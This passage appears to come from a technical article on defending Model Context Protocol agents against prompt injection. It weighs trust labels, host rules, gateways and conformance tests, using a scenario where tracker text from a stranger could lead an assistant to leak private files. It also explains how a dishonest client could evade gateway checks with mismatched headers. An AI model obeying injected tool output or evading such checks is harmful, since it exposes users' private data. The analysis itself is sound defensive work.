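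According to gyorgy, the new fields include a sensitivity level (low, medium or high), a flag for private data, a flag for malicious activity and an attribution. Dumbris gives the rules for combining them over a session. Sensitivity can rise but never fall, once a result sets a flag it stays on, and the list of attributions grows with each new source.

In the programmer's case, the issues might arrive labelled as low sensitivity and attributed to the tracker. Under the design notes, the session would then move to high sensitivity, with the private flag set and the file store added to its attributions. The host could then refuse calls to any tool that reaches outside, or ask her first. This rule would hold whatever the model proposed, if the host enforced it and the labels were right.

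These labels are cruder than those in FIDES, which record who may read each piece of data. None of the fields that gyorgy lists does this, so a host using only those fields would have to treat an e-mail to Ana, who may read the notes, the same way as an e-mail to a stranger. And since sensitivity never falls, the programmer would have to start a new session to use her tools without prompts again.

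Because the server itself attests to the labels, gyorgy concludes that SEP-1913 would make honest servers more expressive without exposing dishonest ones, and that annotations remain part of the user interface and not a security layer. This is right about a malicious server, which could mark its own text as harmless. But the server in the GitHub demonstration was honest. If it had labelled the issue as written by a stranger and the repositories as private, and the host had enforced a rule based on those labels, they would have been part of a security barrier.

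### Labels in use before the standard

GitHub and Microsoft have already gone ahead with labels. pkg.go.dev's *Package ifc* documents confidentiality and integrity labels that GitHub's MCP server can attach to its output for a separate service to enforce. The function that labels a list of issues takes only one input, whether the repository is private. The programmer's own issues and a stranger's therefore get the same label, although GitHub records who wrote each.

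Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* explains how to send labels through MCP's general metadata fields. A client that supports the labels passes them from each result to later calls, and a policy engine checks them. Other clients work as before. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, includes an experimental version of FIDES, which, according to Microsoft, marks every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public, private or tied to a user's identity.

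The metadata field is a good place to test such an idea, and the maintainers recommend it for that, but an ordinary client ignores fields it doesn't recognise. An organisation that runs both the server and the host can define the labels for both. The programmer, who combines one company's host with three other parties' servers, can't use them until their names and meanings are standard.

### Where the proposals stand

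In March 2026, SEP-1913 had four rivals.

| Proposal | Subject | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity labels | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-1561 | A hint that a tool's output may be unsafe | Proposal |
| SEP-1560 | A hint about secrets | Proposal |
| SEP-1487 | A hint about trust | Proposal |

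In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index listed none of the five as accepted or final. The draft changes for the protocol's next revision included nothing on annotations either.

They are very unlikely to make that revision. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November, a proposal has to be final and merged by mid-January. Before that, Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require sponsorship by a working group or the Core Maintainers (who run the project), a working prototype, and approval by more than half of the Core Maintainers in a seven-day vote. A proposal without a sponsor after 180 days goes dormant, although its authors can revive it by finding one.

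Morrow and Reichel lead an interest group on annotations, but Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* limits that group to making recommendations. The group would have to persuade a working group to sponsor SEP-1913, or start a working group itself. The April charter still listed as an open question whether results should carry annotations at all.

The Model Context Protocol roadmap doesn't list trust labels as a deliverable. The protocol's maintainers warned in August that they review proposals within the roadmap's priorities first, though others can still succeed. The closest item on the roadmap is a redesign of tool results, which would be a good time to add a field for origin. But in the same part of the roadmap, the maintainers consider deprecating the existing audience and priority annotations because most implementers haven't adopted them, which is a discouraging precedent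 for another set of optional labels.

### Who could assign the labels

A label is only as good as the knowledge of whoever assigns it, and four parties could do so.

| Who assigns the label | What they know | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Who wrote each item and who may read it, if the service behind it keeps such records | The rest of the session, and whether the host acts on the label |
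| The host, by connection | Which server sent a result, and how far the user trusts that server | Who wrote the text inside the result |
| A registry | The published code and definitions, if it reviews them | Results, and changes that a remote operator makes later |
| An organisation's gateway | Which user calls which tool on which remote server | The model's context, and servers on the user's own machine |

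Labelling by connection is the only method the programmer's host could adopt immediately without anyone else's help. She or the host's developers would mark the tracker and the mailbox as open to strangers and the file store as private. These labels would be coarse, since her own comments on the tracker would count as a stranger's. Metere's admission scheme adds roughly this kind of rule.

A server's labels could refine the host's. The tracker might label a comment as written by the programmer herself, and the host might accept this because it trusts the tracker's operator on that point. It should not accept the same claim from the time-zone company. As with signed definitions, a signature would confirm who made the claim but would not make it true.

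A registry's reviewers could check a tool's annotations before a company allows the tool. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* argues that trustworthy annotations would let a company make rules about combinations of tools without assuming the worst about each one. Stacklok has a commercial interest in such controls, but the argument is sound. The official registry can't currently check annotations because it holds no tool definitions. A registry can only label tools, so it could record that the tracker returns text from strangers but not which comments strangers wrote.

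### What a gateway can see

A company's gateway can block a call whatever the host or the model does. The July revision made this easier by requiring clients that connect over HTTP to copy the method, such as `tools/call`, and the tool's name into headers. A gateway can then refuse every call to `delete_file` without reading the message bodies.

A dishonest client might put a harmless name in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers prevents this by requiring any server that reads the body to reject a mismatch. Older revisions have no such rule, so a gateway SHOULD check the protocol version and reject older traffic. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that otherwise a client using the 2025-11-25 revision can bypass the gateway's rules with unchecked headers. Most enterprises were still on that revision in July, so strictly following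 this advice would have blocked much of their legitimate traffic. A gateway can instead accept older traffic and read the bodies itself.

Headers also reveal little about what a call does. The server chooses which arguments to copy into them, and it SHOULD NOT choose personal data or credentials. A mail server that follows this advice would leave out the recipient, so a gateway that reads only headers couldn't tell an e-mail to Ana from one to a stranger. The model or a malicious client may have chosen the arguments that do appear, such as a customer number used for routing, so gateways and servers MUST check these values against the user's permissions before granting access.

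Rules about a whole session are even harder for a gateway to enforce. To block outside calls after the assistant has read something private, the gateway would have to identify which requests belong to the same conversation, and the July revision removed the session header that might have indicated this. Requests to the programmer's file store also never pass through the gateway, because her host exchanges messages with the file store directly on her laptop. The gateway could process her assistant's requests to read the tracker and send an e-mail without detecting that the assistant had read her notes in between.

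Dumbris suggests that a gateway could infer missing labels from a tool's behaviour and raise an alarm if the tool's labels change. His article promotes a product of this type. The alarm is a useful check, much like pinning. Inferring labels is riskier, because a tool that has only read data so far may still be able to delete it, and the gateway can't observe what a remote server does internally.

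### What a standard can require of hosts

The Model Context Protocol specification concedes that the protocol can't enforce its security principles, which is fair, since the host decides what to do with each message. But the standard doesn't have to limit itself to advising hosts. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July revision requires every result to indicate whether it is complete, tool lists to include a cache lifetime, and HTTP requests to carry the new headers. The maintainers could also require a field for the origin of each result, with "unknown" as a permitted value.

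The specification could also define what a missing label means. Clients MUST already treat a result from an older server as complete if it lacks the new completeness field. A similar rule could make every unlabelled result untrusted, so that omitting the label wouldn't make a server's results more trusted. The four tool annotations already have cautious defaults, but a default protects the user only if the host must act on it. The specification doesn't require a host to do anything about a tool it must assume to be destructive, and it only recommends prompts (SHOULD).

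Requiring labels would make servers harder to write, which is why MCP's designers made annotations optional. Server authors who are forced to supply a label may also accept whatever the development kit inserts. That is tolerable if the kit inserts the most cautious value. A kit that marked everything as trusted would be worse than having no field, because hosts would start to rely on the labels.

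Implementations also need to be tested against the specification. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) compared ten MCP development kits with the specification's clauses and found 1,265 places where non-compliance might create a risk. The researchers reported a random sample of 26 to the maintainers, who acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority. An acknowledgement doesn't prove that an attacker could use the flaw, but the sample suggests that many of the remaining findings deserve attention too.

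The project now has a way to catch such gaps. Under a rule described in the Model Context Protocol proposal SEP-2484, a change that affects visible behaviour can't become final until a test covers it. A development kit must pass all the tests to get the project's top rating, and 80 per cent of them to get the second-highest. The tests cover only what another party can observe, such as messages, headers and login redirects, and not how a client displays information. Failing to follow a recommendation, which the specification marks with SHOULD, produces only a warning.

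A test can observe more of a host's behavior than this exclusion suggests. Suppose the standard said that a host MUST NOT call an outside tool after receiving a result marked private. Whatever the host's internal design, a test could connect it to two servers and a scripted model, have the first server return a result marked private, and check whether the host then called the second. The test would no longer work if the rule let the user approve exceptions, because the second server would receive the same request whether the user had read the prompt carefully and approved it or the host had approved it for her.
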